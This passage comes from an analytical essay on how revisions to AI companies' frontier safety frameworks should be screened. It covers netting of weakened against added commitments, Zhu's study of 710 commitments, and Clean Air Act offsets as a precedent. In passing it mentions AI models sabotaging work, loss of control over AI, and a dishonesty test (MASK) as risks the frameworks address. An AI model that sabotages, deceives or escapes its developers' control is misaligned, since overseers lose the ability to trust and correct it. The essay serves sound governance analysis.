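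They worry less about that loss than other critics do, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. It is fair to give the old commitments less weight for this reason, but a reviewer who does so must apply the same doubt to the new ones. Williams and Freund note, for example, that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even the commitments it still makes regardless of what its rivals do.

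### Whether the additions do the same job

Karnofsky comes closer than anyone else to showing that the additions replace what Anthropic removed. He says the old policy tried to do three jobs at once: recommend what would make AI safe worldwide, provide a structure for assessing risk in public, and push the company to build safeguards quickly. In version 3.0, the recommendations to the industry do the first job, the Risk Reports do the second, and the Roadmap does the third. On this account, nothing is missing, because he never regarded a voluntary pause as a core goal of such policies.

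Yet version 2.2 opened with Anthropic's general pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anyone who reads that pledge literally will say that the old policy also set a limit, and that version 3.0 sets one only in the two cases that depend on competitors.

The claim for the Roadmap is the most persuasive, since the old requirements and the new goals both give staff a reason to do safety work. Karnofsky admits that embarrassment and a poor performance review are weaker threats than having to stop training. He expects realistic goals to make up some of the difference, as a runner may finish faster by chasing a personal record than by chasing the world record. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records an early success on filters, which fits his prediction because it happened without the threat of a pause. But Anthropic had chosen that goal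 partly because it seemed achievable, so meeting it early is little evidence that the company will meet harder ones.

A defence of the revision from inside Anthropic weakens the claim that the Risk Reports offset the weaker commitment. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the older approach had depended on governments turning such policies into regulation. He now thinks that is extremely unlikely, and says version 3.0 relies on transparency instead. A pause reduces risk because the company stops, but a report reduces it only if someone reads it and can make the company act. The reports may prove valuable, but most outsiders currently lack that power.

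### Safeguards that work together

A more general reason to judge revisions whole is that one safeguard's value often depends on another. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can look inside it, and whether the developer is willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. Looking inside a model achieves little if nobody will act on the findings. A screener who reads one clause at a time could miss such connections.

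Suppose a developer's tests detect some share of dangerous models, and the developer holds back some share of those detected. Multiplying the two shares gives the share of all dangerous models that the developer stops.

| Framework | Detected | Held back once detected | Stopped overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Revision A | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Revision B | 90% | 20% | 18% |

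The item-by-item rule flags both revisions because each weakens the promise to hold models back. But revision A is an improvement overall, and blocking it would leave the public less safe. This is the best objection to rejecting every revision the rule flags.

The package rule does no better. With equal weights, revision A scores 40 − 10 = +30 points and revision B scores 40 − 30 = +10, so both pass, even though revision B stops fewer dangerous models than the old version did. A weighted sum assumes that each safeguard contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others, which contradicts the argument from interaction. Someone who believes that safeguards work together should want an evaluator to study how they interact, not rely on a quick total.

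Anthropic's Risk Reports mostly improve the detection of danger, while the duty to pause concerned what happens after danger is detected. Whether version 3.0 resembles revision A or revision B depends on how often the company will hold back a model it has reported to be dangerous, which is hard to estimate from the text of the policy.

### Whether strict rules discourage firm promises

If every weakened commitment causes trouble for developers, they may promise less to begin with. Karnofsky, who helped devise these policies in 2023, says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first design had he known how people would react to revisions. He now favours fewer commitments wherever the company can't foresee what they might require. Public criticism and the difficulty of revising the policy inside the company changed his mind without any screening rule, and a formal rule might add to the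 effect.

He is one person at one company, but his reasoning would apply to any developer that expects to learn from experience. But a developer can protect itself without relying on offsetting improvements by stating in the original commitment when and how it may loosen the terms.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that the change did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

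This is a judgement about overall risk, but it involves no offset, because OpenAI would not have to improve anything else in return. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and OpenAI would make each of these assessments itself. Even so, outsiders know in advance which steps they can hold the company to. They would not know this if OpenAI reserved a general right to trade one commitment for another.

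### Who sets the weights

In practice, the developer decides how much each change matters. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. These people know the company's safeguards better than any outsider, but most of them are also accountable for any harm a strict commitment does to its business.

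Karnofsky openly counts that cost, since he wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He says he does not value business goals for their own sake, and argues that safety measures with high costs and modest benefits lead to backlash, box-ticking and wasted effort. This is a serious argument about what a company can keep up for years. But the weights in the package rule were meant to reflect only importance to safety. If savings to the business also count, a revision can pass even though it leaves the public less safe, so a reviewer would need to see the effect on risk and the savings listed separately.

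Anthropic already judges changes to its working safeguards by their effect on overall risk. Version 3.0 says that when the company makes a lasting change to a safeguard described in a Risk Report, it should try hard not to "significantly increase the level of risk". This would let it swap one safeguard for another. It must also discuss each noteworthy change in its next report and explain what the change means for overall risk. Requiring both is sensible, because readers who disagree with the company's overall assessment can still see the changes behind it.

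An overall judgment of a revision is only as reliable as the list of changes it is based on. OpenAI presented its 2025 revision as a set of "targeted improvements", including its decision to handle the risk of AI persuasion outside the framework. Fortune described the same decision as a move from mandatory testing to voluntary consideration. OpenAI may also have left another change off its list. Briefly's *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety*, a digest of press coverage, reports a former employee's complaint that OpenAI had stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given further training for a particular use) without listing the change. The announcement does not mention such tests. If the former employee is right about the requirement, anyone who judged the revision from OpenAI's own account would have left out that loss.

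## Whether netting lets hard commitments be traded for soft ones

A developer can get a weaker framework past a reviewer by leaving a loss off its list of changes. But even if it listed every change honestly, its framework could still end up weaker if the rule let it trade a hard commitment for soft ones.

### How the trade would work

A hard commitment costs a developer very little on the day it makes it. A promise to pause at some level of capability is free while every model is far below that level. The bill arrives with the first model that reaches it, when customers are waiting and rivals are about to release models of their own. Stelling and colleagues found a hint of this across companies. On 16 of their 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five they count as frontier developers. One explanation they offer is that such companies face less pressure to carry out what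 they have written. (Another is that the leading companies could learn from them.)

Soft commitments constrain a developer very little, because a developer that misses a goal has to explain itself at most, and it can choose goals it was going to pursue anyway. So when a hard commitment starts to restrict what the developer can do, it can write as many soft ones as it likes to offset weakening the hard one.

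Suppose that, on the earlier scale from 0 to 3, the promise to pause has strength 3, each new goal has strength 1, and all the weights are equal. Keeping the promise would cost the developer 100 units of money, and each goal costs 5. If the developer drops the promise and adds four goals, the revision scores −3 + 4 = +1 and passes under the package rule, and the developer spends 20 instead of 100. At present, the developer itself sets the value of each goal. If a stricter reviewer valued each goal at half a point, the developer would need seven goals, which would cost 35. The exchange would still save money unless the reviewer valued each goal at less than about a sixth of a point.

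Nobody has to be cynical for this trade to happen, and the staff who write the new goals may believe in them. They can see exactly what the old promise costs the company this quarter, but its benefit is harder to see because it is the absence of a disaster that might never have happened anyway.

The item-by-item rule blocks this trade at screening, because no number of new goals can change the sign of dᵢ for the lost promise. The developer can still make the trade, but only by convincing a reviewer that the new goals are worth more than the promise.

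### What a promise is worth

A defender of netting can reply that the strength of the wording is the wrong thing to measure. On this view, a commitment's value depends on how much it would reduce risk and how likely the developer is to keep it:

> worth = e × p

where e is the reduction in risk if the developer keeps the commitment, and p is the chance that it does so when the time comes. Suppose a pause would reduce risk by 100 units and a series of public reports would reduce it by 20. Reports are cheap, so the developer is 90% likely to publish them, and the promise to do so is worth 18.

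| Chance that the developer would pause | Worth of the promise to pause | Worth of the promise to report | Effect of swapping them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 18 | Worse by 32 |
| 20% | 20 | 18 | Worse by 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 18 | Better by 8 |
| 2% | 2 | 18 | Better by 16 |

Whether the revision made the public safer depends on whether the chance of a pause is above or below 18%. Two reviewers who put that chance at 20% and 15% would disagree, and it is hard to think of any evidence available beforehand that could show which estimate was better.

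General distrust of the developer changes the verdict only if it lowers one promise's chance of being kept by a larger proportion than the other's. If a reviewer starts from the 20% row and halves both chances, the promise to pause scores 10 and the promise to report scores 9, so the swap is still a loss. There is good reason to lower the chance for the promise to pause more, since pausing is expensive and publishing isn't. But any promise that is easy to keep gets a high p, so the reviewer has to be strict about e. For example, a promise to keep publishing the company's postal address would have a p of almost 1 but would do almost nothing for safety.

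The formula also treats p as fixed, but p partly depends on the rule. Suppose the developer is 20% likely to pause if dropping the promise means facing a reviewer, but only 5% likely if it knows that some new reports will get the revision approved. Under netting, the promise to pause is then worth 5, and the reports look more than sufficient to replace it. But the promise is worth so little partly because netting made it easy to drop. A reviewer who values a promise less because the developer probably won't keep it also lets an unreliable developer offer less in exchange.

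Even a broken promise can do some good if everyone can see the breach. Williams and Freund think that if Anthropic had released a model without adequate safeguards under the old policy, it would have faced heavy public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators. If w is the value of that alarm, the formula becomes

> worth = e × p + w × (1 − p)

With w at 15 and a 10% chance of a pause, the promise is worth 10 + 13.5 = 23.5, which is more than the reports, so the swap is again a loss. Nobody knows the right value for w. Karnofsky would presumably put it near zero, because he doubts that even a pause would persuade other companies to slow down. Missing a goal raises much less alarm than breaking a promise, because the company said from the start that it might miss.

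### A promise few people expected Anthropic to keep

Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of something close to this trade, arguing that its 2026 revision replaced hard commitments with aspirations. He accepts that aspirations make a company more likely to act, but says they do little to hold it to a plan it has decided against. The old commitments had force because people would be angry if Anthropic broke them, and he objects to Karnofsky's treating that anger as another reason to stop making such commitments.

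In his closer reading of the new policy, Mowshowitz finds that vague language has replaced precise language throughout. His main example is the "strong argument" that a developer should make about catastrophic risk, because Anthropic would decide for itself whether its argument was strong. He trusts other developers with that judgement even less. He sees nothing wrong in principle with a framework that includes goals, as long as it also has some hard commitments. He also approves of several things in version 3.0, including the new attention to sabotage by AI models and the plan to keep the existing protections. He therefore objects to replacing hard commitments with goals, and would not have objected to adding the goals to the old policy.

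The usual reply is that Anthropic gave up little because nobody expected it to keep the promise. Even some harsh critics support that premise. Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls the old policy obviously unworkable and says Anthropic should never have published it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, says he never believed it at all. Williams and Freund also thought a pause unlikely.

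Hubinger, on the other hand, had once predicted a substantial chance that the policy would force Anthropic to pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market put the chance at about zero. But Anthropic had dropped the duty to pause by then, so the price is weak evidence of how likely the company was to keep its promise while it was in force.

Many people had relied on the policy. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, says that Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to hard regulation. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and considers version 3.0 an improvement, disputes parts of this. But he accepts that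 the company and many of its employees, himself included, made the commitments seem more ironclad than was justified, and he calls this poor judgement.

Anthropic thus gained from outsiders' belief that p was high. If a reviewer later accepts a low p as a reason to let the company drop the promise in return for some reports, Anthropic gains again, this time from the belief that p was low. The reply is a fair reason to doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and a reviewer may well give it weight, but it is a poor reason to let the revision skip review.

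The reply also applies to whatever replaced the promise. Yudkowsky says that, as far as he can recall, AI companies have gone back on almost every promise of expensive safety work when the time came to pay for it. If he is right, a reviewer should expect companies to keep their cheap promises, whether or not those are the useful ones.

Mowshowitz has said he would be proved wrong by an extended pause that made Anthropic give up something important. The company's decision in late 2026 to delay training by at least six weeks comes fairly close to meeting that test, though people can reasonably disagree about whether six weeks is long enough.

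### What happened to 710 commitments

An argument about one company can't show whether developers in general make this exchange. The closest thing to systematic evidence is Zhu's study of twelve revisions, which covers 710 commitments and used a codebook frozen in September 2026. Zhu looked for each old commitment's counterpart in the newer version, then searched that version for commitments with no predecessor.

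A change counts as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it out of the binding part of the framework. Leaving out any one developer keeps that share between 67% and 78%, so no single company accounts for the result. Nine of the twelve revisions weakened more existing commitments than they strengthened.

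The 75% excludes the 173 commitments that developers added. If they are included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. Existing commitments mostly got weaker, while developers added many new ones. This pattern could arise if developers traded old promises for new ones, or if they replaced failed promises with better ones.

The totals include 54 mixed changes, which Zhu codes as weakened. Leaving them out lowers the share of weakenings to 70%. Coding them as weakened fits the item-by-item rule, but it makes the totals look somewhat worse for developers than a package rule would.

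Developers were also less open about weakenings, leaving 70% of them unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The unidentified share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions that came with some account of the changes. Developers left 62% of additions unidentified, which is close enough to the figure for weakenings that the difference may be due to chance.

This matters for netting because a reviewer who works from the developer's account sees a different balance.

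| Changes in the eight revisions | Weakenings | Strengthenings and additions |
|---|---|---|
| All material changes | 187 | 205 |
| Those the developer's account properly identified | 57 | 83 |

The most extreme case is Google DeepMind's 2025 revision, from version 2.0 to 3.0. Its announcement properly identified eight of the 15 improvements but none of the 17 weakenings. If every change counts as one point, the package rule flags the revision based on the full text but easily clears it based on the announcement. The announcement did vaguely mention some of the weakenings, and if such mentions count, the gap between weakenings and strengthenings across all eight revisions shrinks to 33% against 30%. Zhu does not infer an intent to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may just be more enthusiastic about the new measures.

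Claude models helped with the first coding and, in place of a second human, checked it. They repeated the coding three times, coded 249 disputed items again without seeing the earlier answers, and coded a sample of fifty. On what had happened to each commitment, the two models that coded the sample scored 0.92 for agreement with the final codes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On whether the developer had announced the change, they scored only about 0.6, which is below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The 75% figure is therefore more reliable than the comparison of 70% with 52%. Models from one family may also make the same errors. Anthropic makes these models and wrote some of the frameworks, but the share of weakenings is still 67% excluding Anthropic's revisions.

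### How the two rules treat twelve revisions

The table below applies the package rule to Zhu's counts, with each change worth one point. The last column repeats the test without the added commitments.

| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Package rule | Package rule without additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | Flag | Flag |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | Flag | Flag |
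| OpenAI, 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | Flag | Flag |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | Flag | Flag |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | Clear | Clear |
| Meta, 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | Clear | Clear |
| Microsoft, 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | Clear | Flag |
| Naver, 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | Clear | Flag |
| xAI, February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Flag | Flag |
| xAI, August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | Tie | Flag |
| xAI, December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Clear | Clear |
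| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | Flag | Flag |

The item-by-item rule flags all twelve, although two of those flags depend on a single coding decision. Its value to a reviewer therefore lies in the list of weakened commitments. The median list here has 14 items, which seems manageable, but Anthropic's 2026 list has 56.

The package rule distinguishes between the revisions, but the result depends heavily on how much an added commitment counts. If additions count for nothing, or for half a point each, the rule flags nine revisions. If they count double, it flags only OpenAI's revision and xAI's single change in February 2025, and Anthropic's 2026 revision nets to exactly zero.

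Additions are also the easiest part of the count to inflate. Zhu includes commitments of any strength, so adding a sentence about what the company "may consider" offsets removing one about what it "will" do. A developer could also split one new duty into five sentences and have it counted five times. Some additions are artefacts of incomplete sources. The older framework of the South Korean company Naver is public in English only as a summary, so several promises that look new may have been in the full text.

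Meta's revision contained 70 improvements and 11 weakenings, so the package rule would have flagged it only if each weakening counted for more than six improvements. One of the 11 is a new rule that lets Meta release high-risk models with mitigations. Meta did state this change plainly in its changelog, and the new rule requires strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack and reduce the risk to a moderate level or lower. A reviewer might well approve the change, but under the package rule it would never have reached one, because of the improvements elsewhere in the document.

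Counting every change equally is also unfair to the companies that the item-by-item rule targets. Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve, and now promises to do so at least every twelve months. That counts as one weakening, the same as Meta's. Better weights would help the package rule with both cases, but applying them would mean weighing all 81 of Meta's material changes, which is most of the work of the review.

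### Trading inside a single commitment

A developer can also trade a hard commitment for a soft one without adding anything new, by keeping the commitment's subject and softening its verb. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework and two of Google DeepMind's, and found several examples.

In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them. In August, it said only that it "may" give such experts, or government agencies, unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed its description of the experts from "qualified" to "vetted and qualified". Scored separately, that change would count as an improvement, but a higher standard for outside experts achieves nothing if xAI never has to invite any. xAI had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but the August version said that it "may notify"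 them.

Google DeepMind had said it "will" update its safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough, through further testing and changes to its analysis of threats. In the next version, it said safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" and replaced its list of monitoring sources with "post-market monitoring".

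Stelling and colleagues lowered both companies' scores on the relevant criteria. They add that a developer may simplify its public text while tightening its internal practice, and that some of the original commitments may have been badly judged. An outsider can't tell these cases from a real weakening unless the company explains its changes, and xAI published no explanation.

A later revision by xAI comes closer to a true exchange. According to Zhu, the company's December 2025 framework required models' rate of dishonest answers to be below 50% on a test called MASK. In June 2026, xAI replaced this with a general standard of acceptable risk, including a margin of safety, for every risk it identifies. xAI could fairly call this standard broader, since it covers far more than honesty. But only xAI can say whether it has met the new standard, whereas anyone with access to the model could have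 checked the old figure. A package rule would require weighing the gain in breadth against the loss of a checkable limit. Under the item-by-item rule, with its provision for mixed changes, the loss is enough to flag the revision.

### What would show that developers trade

A company learns most about a commitment when it has to work out how to keep it, so an honest developer would often drop a bad hard commitment shortly before it binds. The timing alone is not enough to show bad faith. Anthropic, for example, may have removed its AI R&D-4 threshold not long before a model would have crossed it. But Thomas, in an exchange Mowshowitz reproduces, says Anthropic staff could follow early discussion of something like the new approach from January 2025. The plan was therefore not a sudden response to one model, although the company may already have expected a model to cross the threshold.

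Existing data are also limited because trading hard commitments for soft ones might be rare today but become common once a rule rewarded it. No one is known to screen revisions with a package rule, so developers don't need offsets to get a revision through, and some don't offer any. Zhu found that in early 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a new text under the same version number, and that the new text no longer covered models that merely match the most capable existing ones. A company that can do this has no reason to offer improvements in exchange for weakening a commitment.

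Researchers could start with the text of the commitments. Zhu has released the old and new wording of every change but did not grade commitments as hard or soft. Human coders could grade them without knowing which had been dropped and which added, judging whether each one names a definite act, how much discretion it leaves, and whether an outsider could tell if the developer broke it. If the dropped commitments were consistently harder than those added in the same revision, developers would in effect be trading hard commitments for soft ones, whatever their reasons.

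Following the additions through later versions would also help. If developers quietly drop or dilute soft commitments a year or two after adding them, reviewers who counted them as offsets gave them too much weight. There is some evidence against this pattern. In April 2026 Anthropic strengthened the outside review arrangements it had introduced in February and made regular briefings for its Long-Term Benefit Trust a formal requirement. Most frameworks have too few versions to study this way so far, but Anthropic has published nine and xAI five.

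Distinguishing trading from learning would require comparing burdensome commitments that were useful with burdensome ones that were not. A developer that is learning should keep more of the useful ones, while a developer that is trading should drop both kinds. The comparison needs an independent judgement of which commitments were useful. It also needs information that companies rarely publish, such as how burdensome each commitment was and whether staff chose the new measures to make up for a particular loss. Internal drafts and board papers would be the best source for this information.

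The clearest test would come if a regulator or a company's board began to judge each revision as a whole. Researchers could compare revisions from before and after the change, and compare them with those of developers not subject to the rule. If developers were trading hard commitments for soft ones, they would begin to publish improvements they used to release separately in the same document as a weakened hard commitment, and more of those improvements would be goals or discretionary clauses.

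## What an offset would have to show before it counted

US air-pollution law is a better precedent for supporters of offsets than nuclear regulation is. For decades it has let industrial plants offset increases in pollution with decreases that meet certain conditions. Similar conditions for safety frameworks could allow some offsets while stopping developers from replacing hard commitments with soft ones.

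### Netting under the Clean Air Act

A large plant in an area that meets national air-quality standards needs a permit before it makes a "major modification". The US Environmental Protection Agency's regulation *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality* (2020) defines this term with a two-step test. The operator first works out whether the project will raise emissions of a pollutant by a significant amount. If so, the operator adds in the other recent increases and decreases at the site, and the plant needs the permit only if the net increase is also significant.

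A decrease has to meet several conditions before the plant can count it:

- It must involve the same pollutant and have about the same significance for public health and welfare as the increase.
- It must fall between five years before construction starts and the date of the increase.
- It must be enforceable in practice by the time construction starts.
- The regulator must not have relied on it for another permit that is still in effect.

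The plant measures the decrease from what it used to emit or what it was allowed to emit, whichever is lower. In an invented example, a new unit will emit 150 tons of a pollutant a year, a rise of 40 tons is significant, and the plant is closing an old boiler.

| Old boiler | Credit for closing it | Net change | Permit needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emitted 120 tons, allowed 200 | 120 | +30 | No |
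| Emitted 120 tons, allowed 80 | 80 | +70 | Yes |
| Emitted 120 tons, allowed 200, closed six years before construction | 0 | +150 | Yes |
| Emitted 120 tons, allowed 200, closure already relied on for another permit | 0 | +150 | Yes |

In the first case, the plant gets no credit for the 80 tons it was allowed to emit but never did. In the second, it gets no credit for the 40 tons it was emitting illegally. The plant also has to count its other emissions increases over the same five years. Under a similar rule, a developer could not claim credit for last year's improvements without also counting what it weakened that year.

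EPA has changed its position on how far these conditions should reach. Under the July 2020 text, only increases counted at the first step for a project that combined new and existing equipment. That November, EPA's final rule (Federal Register, 2020) allowed decreases from the project to count at that step too. EPA (2024) then proposed requiring those decreases to be enforceable. Without that requirement, a plant can avoid the second step by predicting a decrease that nobody can hold it to. Counting offsets when screening a safety framework creates the same weakness.

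Pollution offsets are a limited precedent because a ton of a pollutant is much the same whichever chimney it comes from, while safety commitments have no common unit. The conditions on safety offsets therefore need to be stricter. An offset that failed any of these conditions would earn no credit, but a reviewer could still approve the revision for other reasons.

### What the offset does

An offset should reduce the same hazard as the commitment it replaces, because anyone trying to misuse a model can pick the least protected route. Suppose the developer in the opening example drops its filter and instead checks the identity and employer of everyone who asks detailed questions about dangerous pathogens. The checks would qualify, because they can also keep the answers from people who would misuse them. Better security against theft of the model's weights would not qualify, because it addresses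 a different hazard. Nor would the quarterly reports, which concern misuse but do nothing to stop an attempt under way. A reviewer should judge an offset by its effect on such an attempt, whatever category it is listed under.

This condition could prevent a developer from moving effort to where it would do the most good. If a model poses little cyber risk and a lot of biological risk, moving ten engineers from cyber to biological safeguards may make everyone safer. The developer can defend the move as a correction if it shows that it now needs less protection against cyberattacks. If some cyber risk remains, the developer has to admit that it is weakening its commitment and persuade the reviewer that the change is worth accepting.

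The offset should also be at least as firm as the commitment it replaces. For example, a developer could replace a promise to run a particular filter with a promise to block at least 95% of the dangerous requests in a test set held by an outside body, which could then check the result. A statement such as "We aim to reduce misuse" would not qualify because it doesn't commit the developer to a specific result.

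A developer may object that it can't make firm promises about technology that changes every few months. That is a good reason to leave the method open, as the 95% promise does, but a weaker reason to leave the result open, since the public was relying on the old result. A firm commitment isn't necessarily a useful one, so the reviewer still has to check whether blocking 95% of those requests would protect people as well as the old filter did.

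### When it starts and who can check it

The new measure should be in force before the old commitment lapses. Otherwise the public may have neither for a while, and the developer has little reason to hurry. A company would meet this condition if it ran its old and new filters together for a month before retiring the old one. Meta writes in its 2026 revision, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, that it "is developing further protocols" for staff to report breaches of the framework. Those protocols cannot count as an offset until staff can use them.

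Running two safeguards at once costs money, and it may be impossible if both need the same computing power. The developer could then ask the reviewer to accept a gap of a stated length between the two safeguards, with a temporary measure to cover it. The reviewer would treat the gap itself as a weakening.

Someone outside the company should also be able to check the offset, because otherwise the developer is asking for credit on its word alone. The 95% promise meets this requirement because an outside body runs the test, but a monitoring system does not if only employees can confirm that it exists.

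Secrecy is the most serious difficulty here. Publishing how a filter works can help people get around it, so a company may have good reason to hide its best safeguards. But an outside reviewer can check a safeguard without the public seeing it, much as METR read Anthropic's unredacted sabotage report.

### What the developer already owes

A developer should get no credit for promising what it already has to do. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year, so a promise of annual reviews would add nothing. A promise to have an outside body test the safeguards every three months could count, unless the developer had already made that promise elsewhere.

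Promising to continue an existing practice is a borderline case. The promise has some value because it makes the practice harder to drop, but it does not make anyone safer when the commitment is revised. The air rule credits a plant only for cutting emissions below their actual level, so a reviewer who applied the same standard would not let such a promise offset the loss of a working safeguard.

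This condition can seem unfair to a developer that adopts a safeguard voluntarily and later sees it become law. A reviewer could address this by considering what the developer was required to do when it made the improvement, and by accepting only recent improvements. The air rule's five-year window would be far too long for AI models, which can change greatly within one year. Even a short window would let developers save up improvements to use against later weakenings, so they would also have to count every weakening in the same period.

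Nuclear screeners also require two changes to be linked before considering them together. Under the air rule, a decrease anywhere on the site can count without such a link. For safety frameworks, requiring a link adds fairly little if an offset must already reduce the same hazard. A new filter that replaces an old one would meet both conditions, while the quarterly reports would meet neither.

Linking each offset to a weakened commitment stops a developer from using one improvement twice. Without that link, a developer could cite the same identity checks to justify dropping its filter in March and its account monitoring in September. It would be enough to require the developer to name the commitment each offset is meant to replace, and to use each offset only once. Sometimes one good safeguard really can replace two poor ones. A developer that believes it has such a safeguard should propose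 both losses together, so that the reviewer can see everything it is giving up.

### Who accepts it

An offset should count only if someone outside the developer's management approves it, because managers are accountable for what safeguards cost the business. A board committee with the power to refuse would meet this condition, as long as executives did not control it. An outside reviewer with the same power would be better.

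OpenAI has a body that might meet the condition, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that is outside the company's management. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by this committee, but the word "may" leaves it unclear whether the committee sees any particular decision. Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for updates to its framework, supervised by the Chief AI Officer. Approval by those two executives alone would not meet the condition.

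Outsiders know less than the company about its safeguards and depend on it for most of the evidence, so they may refuse some good offsets. But they can also refuse an offset just because the evidence is poor, which is hard for a manager to do when their product launch depends on the offset.

Very few offsets would meet all seven conditions. If each condition independently excluded 30% of offsets, only about 8% would qualify. A developer could fairly say that this nearly bans offsets, but it could still loosen a commitment by showing that the commitment did no good, or that losing it would do very little harm.

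### Three real revisions

The conditions are easier to judge when applied to changes developers have made. Zhu's collection, assembled by September 2026, contains no later version of the three frameworks discussed here. OpenAI's may soon be out of date. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), though in September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the Preparedness Framework to a new model.

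OpenAI's first framework promised, "We will also continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". The promise was only moderately firm because it did not say how much access OpenAI would give, but shutting out every researcher and government would clearly have broken it. According to Zhu, version 2, released in April 2025, contains only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation.

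The new clause concerns the same safeguard, but OpenAI decides when it applies, so outsiders would struggle to show that the company had broken it. The clause is better seen as what remains of the old promise than as an offset. OpenAI's twelve-item changelog did not mention the change, so the company proposed no offset for it. The revision contains ten new commitments by Zhu's count, but a reviewer should treat one as offsetting this loss only if it gives outsiders similar access.

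Judged by numbers alone, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, is a good candidate for offsetting, because Zhu counts 21 improvements over version 3.0 (10 strengthened commitments and 11 new ones) and only six weakenings. In its changelog, the company properly identified eight of the strengthened commitments and six of the new ones. It properly identified none of the weakenings, though it vaguely mentioned at least three.

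Google DeepMind could not have offered a proper offset for a loss it had not identified. The totals also don't show whether any of the 21 improvements reduces the same hazard as one of the six weakened commitments. To find out, a reviewer would have to compare the two texts and ask the company which improvement, if any, was meant to replace each loss. The company might have good answers, and some of the six may not matter much, but the large number of improvements doesn't justify skipping the questions.

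In April 2026, Meta replaced the heading "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations", which requires validated safeguards before release. The change may be smaller than the headings suggest. As Zhu quotes it, the old version also included the instruction to "Implement mitigations to reduce risk to moderate levels", so it may have allowed release once those mitigations worked.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework "more rigorous". Two of the framework's requirements could be cited as offsets for the old release rule.

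| Condition | Validated safeguards before release | A preparedness report for each release |
|---|---|---|
| Same hazard | Yes | No, because publishing a report doesn't hold back a model |
| At least as hard | Not quite, because Meta judges whether the safeguards are sufficient | Partly, because Meta must publish, but only "in a timely manner" |
| In force in time | Yes | Yes, and Meta published one for its Muse Spark model in April |
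| Open to outside checks | Partly, through the reports | Yes |
| Not already owed | Partly, because the old version also called for safeguards | Partly, because SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments |
| Linked to the weakening | Yes | Not clearly |
| Accepted outside management | No sign of it | No sign of it |

Neither requirement meets every condition, but the one for validated safeguards comes much closer. If an outside body had to confirm before release that the safeguards reduced the risk to a moderate level, Meta would have a strong offset. The detailed reports could give that body some of the evidence it needed.

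Meta also added loss of control over AI systems to the dangers its framework covers. This may be one of the best parts of the revision, but it concerns a different danger, so it does not offset a looser rule on releasing models that could help someone build a weapon.

### A two-stage procedure

The item-by-item rule and the conditions on offsets can work together. In the first stage, the developer publishes the old and new wording of every commitment it proposes to weaken, including those it wants to delete or move to another document. Outsiders then have, say, two weeks to add anything the developer missed. Nobody considers offsets at this stage, and the old commitments stay in force.

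Zhu proposes a similar legal duty, which would require developers to list every material change to a commitment and state its direction. A redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, would meet most of this requirement. Anthropic published one for the change from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its policy, and Zhu found that it marked all five material changes. But Anthropic did not state the direction of two of them in anything it published, so readers had to work that out themselves.

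Letting outsiders add to the list matters because developers miss things or leave them out. For example, according to a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 framework, compressed or fine-tuned versions of a model below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Zhu found no mention of this in the changelog.

In the second stage, a reviewer evaluates each weakened commitment and publishes the result. The developer has to offer at least one of three defences: the old commitment was mistaken, the loss does very little harm, or a named offset makes up for it. If the developer names an offset, the reviewer applies the seven conditions and then judges whether the offset does enough to replace what the public is losing, because an offset can meet all seven and still be too small.

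The reviewer should also state what would show the judgement was wrong. Under the air rule, a project that significantly increases emissions, both by itself and across the site, is a major modification even if the operator predicted otherwise. Likewise, if a developer promises that a new filter will block 95% of dangerous requests and it blocks only 60%, the developer should lose credit for the filter and have to restore the old safeguard or justify doing without it.

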